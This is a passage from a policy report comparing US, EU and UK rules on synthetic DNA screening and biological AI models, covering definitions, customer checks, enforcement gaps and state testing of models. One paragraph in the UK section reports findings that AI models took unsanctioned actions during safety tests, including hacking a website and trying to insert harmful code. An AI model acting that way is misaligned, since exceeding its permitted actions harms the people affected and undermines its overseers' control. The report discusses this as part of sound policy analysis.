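The narrow definition covers only sequences from agents that the law already regulates, so suppliers can apply it without judging for themselves which sequences are dangerous. It is also consistent with other laws, because a government that lets people buy an organism freely has little reason to restrict pieces of its DNA. In 2010 HHS rejected requests for a broader definition, saying that nobody could yet draw up objective criteria for which other sequences make an organism dangerous. A National Academies study that year found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

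Supporters of a broader definition argue that the legal lists leave out harmful sequences. The advisory board that proposed tying grants to screening also suggested exploring a definition based on function. When HHS consulted on revising its guidance in 2020, Epstein and colleagues found general agreement on screening for more than regulated agents. But respondents worried about how to define the additional sequences, who would keep the list current as knowledge of disease changed, and how much extra work the change would create for suppliers and researchers.

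A narrow definition misses some harmful sequences, including new ones, while a broad one stops more harmless orders and requires more expert review. A gene that helps a bacterium survive inside a patient may also help a harmless relative survive in soil, so a gene's function does not always show whether an order is dangerous. A broad definition suits AI-designed sequences better, but only if screeners can apply it without overwhelming suppliers with false alarms.

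NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for drawing this line. This is better than leaving each supplier to guess, and NIST can update an algorithm faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. Companies are also developing new methods. A *Wired* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire says the start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. NIST's testing would let buyers check such claims.

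Recommendations on how much to disclose are also in some tension. Mehta and Hopkins want NIST's standards to be public so that small suppliers can comply without building expensive systems. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want policies and disclosures to avoid making weak suppliers easy to identify. NIST could achieve both aims by publishing its requirements but keeping detailed test results confidential. Some screening systems already protect sensitive data. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences, so customers need not reveal their designs and nobody can read the database.

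### Objections and replies

Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy while criticizing its limits. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article that relays reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also approves but objects that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding.

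Estimates of how much work this leaves out depend on the measure used. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of US human pathogen research without federal funding at about 25 per cent. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds about 75 per cent of US life sciences research, which also leaves about 25 per cent. Neither figure measures DNA orders, and pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers, so the uncovered share of orders could be larger.

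The usual reply is that suppliers with both public and private customers will find it simpler to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes they will, and under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders. NTI objects that nothing enforces this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Mehta and Hopkins provide evidence for both views, reporting that the major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024 while smaller ones were inconsistent. The funding condition will therefore probably strengthen screening at companies that already do it, and have the least effect on those that most need pressure to screen.

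Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins answer that US buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet American standards. They think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate is for a rule that covers the whole US market, but NSTM-6 covers only part of it.

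Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but the known share is far below the goal Monrad and colleagues set for 2030, which is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to check both orders and customers.

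Gronvall notes that the controls apply only to newly made benchtop synthesizers, not to those already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed licensing both synthesizers and the chemicals they use. Licensing the chemicals could extend controls to older machines, because they also need fresh supplies, but it would add paperwork to a great deal of harmless research.

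Esvelt also thinks the minimum length of 50 nucleotides leaves a gap. The counterargument is that a lower limit would produce many more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to match a dangerous one by chance. In the 2020 consultation, respondents broadly supported a screening length of 40 to 50 nucleotides, below the 200 that HHS then used. Gronvall adds that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in an outbreak of any origin.

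The policy gives NIST a great deal of work but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency will get enough money to do so much so quickly. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* programme was already working with industry on better screening standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Regularly testing every screener and supplier is a much larger job, but without it the new certificates would prove little more than the old attestations did. Esvelt expects a heavy workload for university biosafety officers, whose institutions also have to meet the July policy's deadline of January 2027.

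A future president can revise or cancel NSTM-6, which calls for a review at least every four years. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that such reversals could weaken the market incentive to invest in screening. The history of the 2024 framework supports this warning. But both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted to tie screening to federal funding, so a complete reversal seems less likely than another period of delay and confusion.

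### The proposals for a law

Most of these objections lead to the same proposal, a statute that covers every supplier. On 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organize the letter. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Esvelt and some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium also signed it.

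The signatories had different reasons to ask for regulation. A law would stop careless competitors from undercutting DNA companies that already screen. The AI companies would give up little by supporting one, because the new duties would apply to DNA suppliers and not to AI models. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and could benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. Free screening software reduces that risk, though suppliers would still have to pay for expert review and customer checks.

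The main Senate proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The duty would apply to all suppliers that sell to US customers, and AEI adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial testing. The bill would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for trying out biosecurity tools, and require the government to assess its existing biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps.

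H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan bill in the House. NTI sees strengths in both it and the Senate bill, and wants their sponsors to merge them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to US or foreign customers, which is broader than the Senate bill's coverage as AEI describes it. The Commerce Department would be the regulator. It would have one year to issue binding rules and would have to review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences.

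The most important change would be that a law could punish suppliers directly, even those that have never sold to a federal grantee, whereas NSTM-6 relies on buyers' fear of losing federal money. Mehta and Hopkins write that S. 3741 includes a concrete enforcement mechanism for this purpose.

A statute can also make a mistake hard to correct. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. This definition arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a felony. A federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later. ARI therefore wants Congress to require screening but leave the technical details to a process that agencies can update without new legislation.

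Lawmakers in California and New York have introduced their own screening bills. Gammack credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, so he prefers a national law.

Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law by mid-November 2026. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. If lawmakers meet that target and the Commerce Department takes the full year to write its rules, binding requirements for suppliers to private buyers would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, after NSTM-6 is due to be fully in force.

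## The European Union's AI Act and proposed Biotech Act

The European Union (EU) relies more on legislation than the United States does. Its general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a second law, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), which would require anyone who supplies the riskiest synthetic DNA to check the recipient. Both are regulations, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, so their obligations do not depend on receiving a research grant. The Commission accepts that the AI Act does not cover some biological foundation models. The Biotech Act would have experts monitor those models but would place no duties on their developers.

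### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act governs the supply and use of AI systems and models in the EU. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models have "systemic risk" (roughly, the potential for society-wide harm). The Act presumes systemic risk when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A Code of Practice for providers covers chemical and biological risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

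Chan and colleagues give figures showing that chatbots help more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. The best model scored 43.8 per cent on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In another study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. But in a randomized trial of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Current models are stronger than those in the trial, so its result may not hold for them. A good risk assessment therefore has to test both whether a model's advice is correct and what people can do with it.

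### A protein model and a chatbot

The AI Act excludes systems that developers build solely for scientific research. If a university team trained a model on protein sequences to propose new enzymes, the model would probably fall outside the Act. The exclusion would be harder to claim if a spin-out company later sold the model to drug manufacturers, because research would no longer be its only purpose.

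Even without the exclusion, the duties described above apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines on which models qualify use training compute and modality (the kind of material a model works with) as criteria. Both probably weigh against classifying the protein model as general-purpose, because it works with amino-acid sequences and may need far less compute than a chatbot. However, a large protein model could be called general within biology, because it may help to predict a structure, rank mutations and design a new molecule, which biologists would regard as different tasks.

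The Commission does not seem to think that this kind of generality always brings a model under the AI Act, since its Biotech Act proposal refers to "AI models in biological applications" that the AI Act does not cover. That description fits both specialised tools and biological foundation models such as Evo 2, but the Commission names no model and offers no test for borderline cases.

If the protein model did count as general-purpose, its developer could avoid some duties by releasing it as open source, unless the model posed systemic risk.

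A large commercial chatbot is much easier to classify because it works with text, performs many kinds of task and has uses far beyond research. If its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk and the provider has the extra duties, even if it releases the weights.

The two systems can nevertheless do some of the same work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, autonomously designed protein binders that laboratory experiments then validated. AlphaProteo was built for the same task. The legal treatment of a protein design tool can therefore depend on the breadth of its other abilities, even though that breadth is a weak indicator of the protein's risk.

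Like Sandbrink, the Commission warns that general-purpose models can "lower the barrier" to misuse, while specialised biological models can raise the "ceiling of harm". The AI Act addresses the first problem more fully than the second. When an AI agent operates a specialised tool, the Act may impose duties on the provider of the agent's general-purpose model but none on the tool's developer.

Chan and colleagues propose tying responsibilities to what a system can do. They treat predicting a protein's structure, generating a genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as separate achievements, and want evaluators to focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm. This approach would suit biological models better than a compute threshold, but a developer may not know what a model can do until someone tests it. A workable rule could select models for testing by the type of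 data they were trained on, as in the National Academies' "if-then" strategy, and then use the test results to decide which models need safeguards.

### The purpose and status of the Biotech Act

Most of the Biotech Act is industrial policy. According to the European Parliament's summary, its aim is to help innovations move from the laboratory to the market. The Commission wants faster permits for important projects, more investment and quicker approval of clinical trials. It also wants wider use of AI in biotechnology, and would support testing facilities and better datasets for that purpose.

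The proposed Biotech Act's biosecurity rules are in a chapter on biodefence and misuse. The Commission defends them partly on economic grounds. Member states have different requirements for screening, customer checks and reports of suspicious orders, so a company that sells across borders has to follow several sets of rules. Careful companies also bear costs that their competitors can avoid. According to the Commission, industry, including some smaller firms, asked for a common framework.

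The Commission adopted its proposal for the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 and sent it two days later to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Parliament and the Council can both amend the proposal, and they must agree on a text before it can become law. The provisions described here come from the Commission's original proposal.

### Checks on products of concern

The European Commission proposes strict controls for a small group of "biotechnology products of concern". The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) give as examples certain sequences of concern and benchtop synthesizers that can make them. An annex would list all of these products, along with any thresholds and exclusions.

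People could obtain or use a listed product only if they had a "legitimate need", which means a peaceful purpose within recognised research or business. The rule would cover buyers in the EU and exports to buyers elsewhere. It would apply regardless of who funded the work, whereas NSTM-6 leaves a gap for privately funded research in the United States.

Suppose a vaccine company in France orders a listed viral gene from a supplier in Germany. The supplier must obtain proof of the buyer's identity, the company's name, documents showing that the company is genuine, and an explanation of the intended use. It must then judge whether the order makes sense, using evidence such as the buyer's publications, previous refused orders, and whether the company has suitable facilities and biosafety arrangements. Checking the facilities and biosafety arrangements helps prevent accidents as well as deliberate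 misuse.

The supplier must record every transaction and keep the records for three years. It can skip the other checks if it has verified the same customer within the past five years and the new order does not differ significantly in nature or scale. This reduces paperwork for regular customers, but their staff and projects can change in that time, so the supplier would still need to notice when an order no longer fits what it knows about the customer.

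If the order is suspicious, the supplier must refuse it and report it to a national contact point within 24 hours of reaching that conclusion. The contact point would belong to law enforcement and the national inspection authority or have direct links to them. Signs of a suspicious order include an affiliation that the supplier cannot verify and a customer with no plausible need for the product.

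Suppliers that are not businesses must make the same customer checks, even for products they give away. If the French company's university partner wants to pass some of the DNA to a laboratory at another university, it must first check the recipient. Colleagues with the same employer can share material without this check. Scientists often exchange materials with outside collaborators, so universities would need a procedure simple enough for a busy laboratory to follow.

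| Who | Main duty under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Business that sells a listed product | Verify the customer, record the transaction, and refuse and report suspicious orders |
| Online marketplace | Have procedures to detect suspicious orders, and refuse and report them |
| University or scientist supplying an outside laboratory | Make similar checks on the recipient |
| Buyer or user | Have a legitimate need |
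| Supplier of a benchtop synthesizer | Ensure that the machine can screen for sequences of concern |
| Developer of an AI-enabled biological tool | No specific duty, unless the tool becomes a listed product |

The proposed Biotech Act would require benchtop synthesizers sold in the EU to have a built-in mechanism that screens for sequences of concern. It would bar the machines from storing the database of those sequences unencrypted or in a form that users could extract. The proposal does not specify how authorities would test the mechanism before sale, although the Commission could issue guidance on the requirements.

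These customer checks would not apply to medicines that regulators have already authorised, even if the medicines contain genetic sequences. The exemption would not cover a separate piece of synthetic DNA.

The proposal does not make clear how the controls would affect publication. Its main examples are physical DNA and equipment, which suggests that a scientist could still publish a sequence in a journal. But the recital on sharing within one institution exempts "knowledge and material", which implies that giving knowledge to outsiders might sometimes count as supply. The Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by stating that the controls do not cover ordinary scientific publication.

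### The list and AI-designed sequences

The system's ability to detect AI-designed sequences would depend on the list. A list of only known sequences would have the same weakness as the older US screening method. Chan and colleagues show how much the sequence of a working protein can differ from natural ones with ProGen, a protein language model. It produced working versions of a common, harmless enzyme, some of which shared only 31 per cent of their sequence with natural proteins.

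The Commission could change the list through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. It could add products, adjust thresholds and revise technical details as the science changes. A new Advisory Group on Biosecurity would recommend updates. This flexibility is useful, but it would leave much of the law's effect to later Commission decisions. Suppliers will want warning of changes, since each one could require new software or more expert review.

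Companies that sell in both the EU and the United States could face two definitions, one from the EU list and another from the US standards. Mehta and Hopkins recommend that the United States align its system with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Commission likewise wants its rules to take account of good practice elsewhere, so that European companies can operate globally. A shared technical standard would achieve more than general statements of compatibility because suppliers could use the same screening system for both markets.

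### Inspection and penalties

Each member state would appoint an inspection authority able to demand records, visit premises and make test purchases, including online. It would also have to arrange risk-based audits of suppliers and run exercises to test how suppliers and officials respond to an incident. Test purchases are especially useful because they show how a supplier handles an order, while records mostly show what it intended to do or says it did.

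A member state could fine a business up to 5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. Member states would set their own penalties for breaches by universities and individual scientists.

Enforcement could still vary between countries, because national authorities would do most of it. One country might make regular test purchases while another relied on paperwork, and states would be allowed, but not required, to impose the turnover-based fines. The Commission could request records, run training exercises and monitor the national authorities. If it used these powers actively, suppliers would have less reason to base themselves where inspections were weakest.

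The three-year limit on records may also hinder investigations. An investigator who traces an incident to DNA bought four years earlier could find that the supplier has deleted the order. NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. A shorter period means storing less personal and commercial information, but the case for a longer period seems stronger for a small list of high-risk products.

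### The provisions on AI models

The proposed Biotech Act addresses biological AI mainly through the Advisory Group on Biosecurity. The Commission would appoint up to 25 independent experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI to the group. They would monitor what biological models can do throughout each model's life cycle, work with the developers and help write guidance on responsible practice.

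If the group has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act poses "biological systemic risk", it must send a qualified alert (a formal, reasoned warning) to the Commission and the member states. The group can decide to do this collectively, or the process can be started by at least half of its members, which would take 13 people in a full group of 25. The alert must identify a contact for the developer and give the facts behind the concern.

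If the AI Act covers a model, the advisory group would inform the Act's existing scientific panel, which could alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps carry out the Act. A warning about a chatbot can therefore be handled under a law that already places duties on the provider. For a protein model outside the AI Act, the Commission and the member states would have to take "appropriate measures", which the proposal does not define.

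The section on misuse does not require developers to test a biological model for dangerous abilities, give the advisory group access to it, or notify anyone before training or releasing it. An alert does not automatically stop a release, and an alert issued after the release comes too late to recall the weights. The group could act earlier if developers voluntarily shared their plans, as the more cautious ones might.

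The threshold for an alert is also unclear, because the proposal's definitions do not include "biological systemic risk". The experts would have to decide, for instance, whether a model qualifies if it predicts one dangerous property of a virus, or only if it could help design a complete pathogen. Some discretion is sensible while the science is changing, but publishing what the group looks for would help developers choose between open release and managed access before any alert.

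The list of products of concern is a possible second route. The definition of these products includes software "with significant potential for biological misuse", and the Commission can add categories by delegated act. If the Commission listed a biological tool, supplying it would require checks on each recipient, even if it were free. A public download would be very hard to reconcile with those checks, and the recitals state that listed products should not reach the general public.

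This would let the EU require managed access to a model that the AI Act does not cover. It would also be a major decision for open science, made through a procedure meant mainly for technical updates. The separate provisions on AI alerts suggest that the Commission does not intend to list biological models routinely. If legislators want to keep this option, they should specify which abilities justify it and require the Commission to consider the harm to research. If they do not want to keep it, they should exclude AI models from the definition of software.

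The proposal also leaves a gap in research oversight. One recital calls for a risk-based framework for dual-use research of concern, including AI models in biological applications, but the articles on misuse do not require anyone to assess a research project before it begins. The US policy of July 2026 requires such a review for some laboratory work. The EU would check whether a scientist may obtain a listed sequence, but these articles would not require a review of the decision to build the model that designed it.

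### Balancing security, research and industry

Research institutions have good reason to worry about the customer checks. Universities would have to decide what proof to accept from foreign collaborators, and small laboratories could lose time on each exchange. The Commission replies that its controls would cover only the products with the highest risk and most serious consequences, and that they should respect academic freedom. The burden on researchers would depend largely on how short the list of covered products stays. A scientist who works with ordinary enzymes might never notice the law, while a pathogen laboratory would deal with it regularly.

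Amateur biologists could find the rules harder to meet. A community laboratory with a registered organisation, trained staff and suitable equipment might be able to show a legitimate need, but an individual working at home probably could not. That limit is reasonable for the most dangerous sequences, though a broad list of sequences would begin to exclude people from harmless experiments.

Common rules would appeal to established DNA companies for the same reason as in the United States. Smaller suppliers may worry more about audits, expert review and the judgement each customer check requires. The allowance for repeat customers and clear Commission guidance would both reduce these burdens. Mehta and Hopkins's warning that rules can favour large suppliers would also apply in Europe if the final requirements depended on expensive proprietary systems.

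The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls for a European network of biomanufacturing facilities in its submission on the Biotech Act. It argues that better infrastructure for making vaccines and other medical countermeasures would leave Europe better prepared for new threats. Such a network would not replace controls on DNA orders, because even a fast vaccine programme begins after a threat has appeared.

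The Commission has also planned a second Biotech Act for areas beyond health. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the Call for Evidence for the EU Biotech Act II* argues that Europe's bioeconomy strategy gives too little attention to technologies that combine biology and computing, and treats them mostly as a workforce training issue. It recommends that the second law make them a priority. More public support for these technologies could also produce more biological models that the AI Act does not cover. Requiring a risk assessment as a condition of that support would be a modest first step toward covering them, because it would affect only the supported projects.

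The proposed Biotech Act would support projects to detect new and engineered pathogens across Europe. One way for a project to qualify is to share its sequencing data promptly through the European Nucleotide Archive, where other researchers can use it to improve detection. The article on these projects sets no separate condition for using the data to train AI models. Fast sharing is valuable during an outbreak, and most sequences would reveal little about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Data that links genetic changes to greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment deserves closer attention, because a model could learn much more from it.

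## British guidance, state testing and plans for a law

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so EU laws on AI and biotechnology bind British companies mainly when they do business in the EU. Britain's own rules for DNA orders are voluntary. A government institute tests AI models for biological risk, but only with the developers' agreement. Older laws make it a crime to build biological weapons, or to keep certain pathogens without telling the government. In August 2026, the press reported that ministers were considering a law on screening DNA orders.

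### The screening guidance of October 2024

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) expects of everyone who supplies, orders or uses synthetic DNA or RNA in the UK, whoever funds the work.

Suppliers have the most to do. Before filling an order, a supplier should obtain the customer's name and address, the name of someone authorised to buy for the organisation, and a statement of purpose. It should also ask for at least one more piece of evidence, such as a publication record, a tax registration number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. Customers should update these details at least every 18 months, whereas the proposed EU rules would let a supplier rely on an earlier check for five years.

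The supplier should then screen every sequence of 50 nucleotides or more, the same minimum that the United States adopted in 2026. If it finds a sequence of concern, it should tell the customer and ask what the material is for. A supplier that still has doubts should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police. The supplier should keep its records for three years.

DSIT's guidance first defines a sequence of concern broadly, as one known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Like the American guidance of 2010, it then narrows the definition to sequences whose closest match is a regulated agent. The recommended method therefore has the same weakness with AI-designed sequences. Suppliers may use another method if they judge it better, but the guidance sets no standard for judging this. It mentions AI as a technology that may increase the risk but makes no recommendations for developers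 of AI tools.

Under the British guidance, makers of benchtop synthesizers should verify customers before selling them machines that can produce sequences of concern, and should build in screening and user authentication. If a machine runs only on chemicals that the manufacturer sells, the manufacturer should also check the buyers of those chemicals, including customers who acquired the machine before the guidance existed. This goes further than the American policy of November 2026, which does not cover machines already in laboratories, but the British guidance is not binding.

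Scientists who order sequences of concern should volunteer information about their work and keep records for three years of their orders and any transfers to colleagues.

Parliament has not made these recommendations law, so a supplier that ignores them faces no penalty. Unlike the American policy, the guidance does not make research grants depend on compliance. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) calls the guidance voluntary and says that ministers could make it statutory if they thought this necessary. Suppliers that follow it should say so on their websites, which helps customers choose between them, but the guidance does not provide for inspections to check the claim.

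It is hard to tell how many suppliers comply. In a parliamentary answer in February 2026, the minister Lord Vallance said DSIT was monitoring uptake of the guidance and assessing its effect (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). DSIT also commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to study what British suppliers and users do, and what stops them from doing more. The results do not appear to be public.

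### What existing law forbids

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. According to DSIT's summary of the law, the Act also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

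The Act depends on purpose and has no list of species, so it applies to AI-designed viruses as well as natural ones. But it deals with physical things. A protein model is not a biological agent, and software built for medicine is not equipment designed for hostile use. A prosecutor might argue that someone who designed a pathogen on a computer, intending to make and use it, had already begun to "develop" a weapon. Even if a court agreed, the argument would not affect a scientist whose model, released in good faith, was later misused by a stranger.

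Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates laboratories that hold the pathogens and toxins listed in the Act's Schedule 5. They must notify the Home Office, the interior ministry, before keeping or using this material, and an offence can bring up to five years in prison. Besides whole organisms, the schedule covers DNA or RNA that can encode an infectious form of a listed micro-organism, that is derived from one and would make another organism more harmful, or that codes for a listed toxin. A laboratory may therefore have to notify the Home Office about a tube of synthetic DNA even if it has no living pathogen.

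The same sequence in a computer file probably falls outside Part 7, because the duty concerns keeping or using a substance. It is also somewhat unclear whether the duty covers AI-designed DNA that a laboratory has made. A model trained on thousands of viral genomes might propose a gene that works like one in a listed virus but has a substantially different sequence. Lawyers could disagree about whether the gene derives from that virus, and the answer might decide whether a laboratory that made it had to notify anyone.

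The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 partly make up for this uncertainty. DSIT says that genetic modification work under these regulations requires permission from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The regulations do not apply to ordinary pieces of synthetic DNA, but they treat a full-length viral genome as a micro-organism if it could be infectious. They apply regardless of who funds the work, so they cover a privately funded company that makes an unlisted AI-designed virus, a case the American rules do not always cover.

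A separate licensing system for animal pathogens covers genetic material that could produce a listed pathogen when introduced into a suitable biological system. A British version of the livestock virus project described earlier might need such a licence as well as permission for the genetic modification.

Export control is the only British law in DSIT's summary that expressly includes software. Exporters need a licence for items on the government's control lists, which cover goods with both civil and military uses and the technology and software associated with them. Exporting a program closely tied to a controlled item could therefore require a licence. But these controls concern exports and create no general duty to assess a biological model before using or releasing it in Britain.

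### Testing by the AI Security Institute

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced AI models. In its 2025 progress report, it says it has a standing capability to assess how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It has also worked with companies on reducing the risks and on setting their own thresholds, the levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards.

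The institute has no statutory right to inspect a model. It has tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company could legally refuse it access. It also cannot block a release because of poor test results. It can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after the developer has published the weights.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in the institute's recent tests, models performed better on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists often use to carry genes into cells, from start to finish. Designing a plasmid involves several decisions that have to fit together, so a model can answer questions about each step correctly and still produce a design that fails.

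This result complicates the common finding that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work, because plasmid design is computer work. It suggests that completing a whole task can be difficult for a model even without laboratory work. The finding applies only to the models the institute tested, and newer ones may do better. A model might also do better with specialist software or a competent human partner, so failure when working alone is not strong evidence of safety.

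The institute has also studied whether models stay within their instructions. In August 2026 it published findings that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website and trying to insert harmful code. The same behaviour would be a biosafety problem in an agent that could order materials or operate laboratory equipment, although these incidents did not involve biology.

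Testing will probably expand. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The money will fund more research and evaluations, but it does not give the institute a right of access.

### The plans of August 2026

In the House of Lords on 9 July 2026, a member described the abilities of Evo 2 and asked whether Britain now needed mandatory regulation of synthetic DNA (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister replied that the process would be voluntary at first but that the government was looking at what it could regulate.

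About a month later, Bloomberg reported more definite plans. The Straits Times published the article as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, and The Star published it on 13 August as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter said ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation. One option was to amend existing law to require screening. Suppliers would have to establish that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

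The report did not identify which law ministers might amend. Part 7 of the 2001 Act is a plausible choice because it already covers some synthetic DNA and gives the Home Office a role. But its duties concern laboratories that hold dangerous material, so Parliament would have to add duties for companies that sell DNA, including those whose orders turn out to be harmless. If the amendment relied on the existing schedule, the doubt about AI-designed sequences would also remain.

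Second, The Straits Times says that officials were considering whether, and how far, to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large collections of genome data. Unlike a screening requirement, such a rule could apply before anyone trained a model. The government's 2025 progress report had already promised "proportionate policy solutions" to risks from biological data.

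The effect of any rule depends heavily on which genomes the officials have in mind. Researchers use human genome collections to study inherited disease, and these collections raise questions of privacy and commercial value, but they are much less relevant to designing pathogens than data on viral mutations. A rule that treated all genome data alike would obstruct a lot of medical research for little extra security.

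No screening bill or formal consultation appears to have followed by mid-November. It is unclear who would prepare one, because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to disband the technology department that wrote the guidance.

In October Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said he gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other misuse of AI, though he stressed that the danger was "not yet realised". He also announced a new centre within MI5 to assess threats from AI, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

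The government's main public measure since August has been to fund an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit announced on 24 October. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, largely as credits for using their models and computing power. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops biological AI models, will also take part. The government is therefore encouraging some partnerships between AI companies and biologists while considering whether to restrict others, and has not yet published criteria for telling them apart.

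### Voluntary guidance and a small market

DSIT can revise guidance as the science changes without needing time in Parliament. Voluntary rules also spare small companies and laboratories from penalties while it is still unclear which checks are practical.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has influenced this approach. It ran a workshop on DNA screening for DSIT in October 2023, a year before the guidance appeared. Smith, Rose and colleagues set out CLTR's advice on AI-enabled biological tools in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. They opposed immediate regulation because nobody yet understood the risks and possible safeguards well enough to write rules with the right scope.

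They proposed three steps instead. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, would regularly assess biological tools by reviewing the literature and consulting experts, because they did not think testing the tools directly was practical at the time. The institute and the national research funder would pay for work on technical safeguards. DSIT would write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily.

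The government has partly adopted the first proposal. Its advisory panel on responsible innovation, which includes CLTR, meets every quarter to look for emerging risks and has made the combination of AI and engineering biology a priority, but this falls short of a regular assessment of the tools themselves. On safeguards, the government's 2025 progress report describes work on advanced AI but no research programme specific to biological tools. It also does not list guidelines for developers of these tools among the government's achievements or its plans for the following year.

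CLTR's reason for waiting applies much less to DNA orders, because suppliers have screened them for two decades and DSIT has already set out what a responsible supplier should do. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) supports a mandatory rule and cites an analysis of the UK which found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such ratio depends heavily on the assumed likelihood and cost of a rare attack, so it is better evidence that screening is cheap than of the exact return.

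The more serious objection to a British law is that DNA is easy to ship. A duty that applied only to British suppliers would not stop customers from ordering abroad, and it could send business to foreign competitors with weaker checks. The Straits Times notes that British regulation can have only a limited effect without coordination with the other main centres of gene synthesis.

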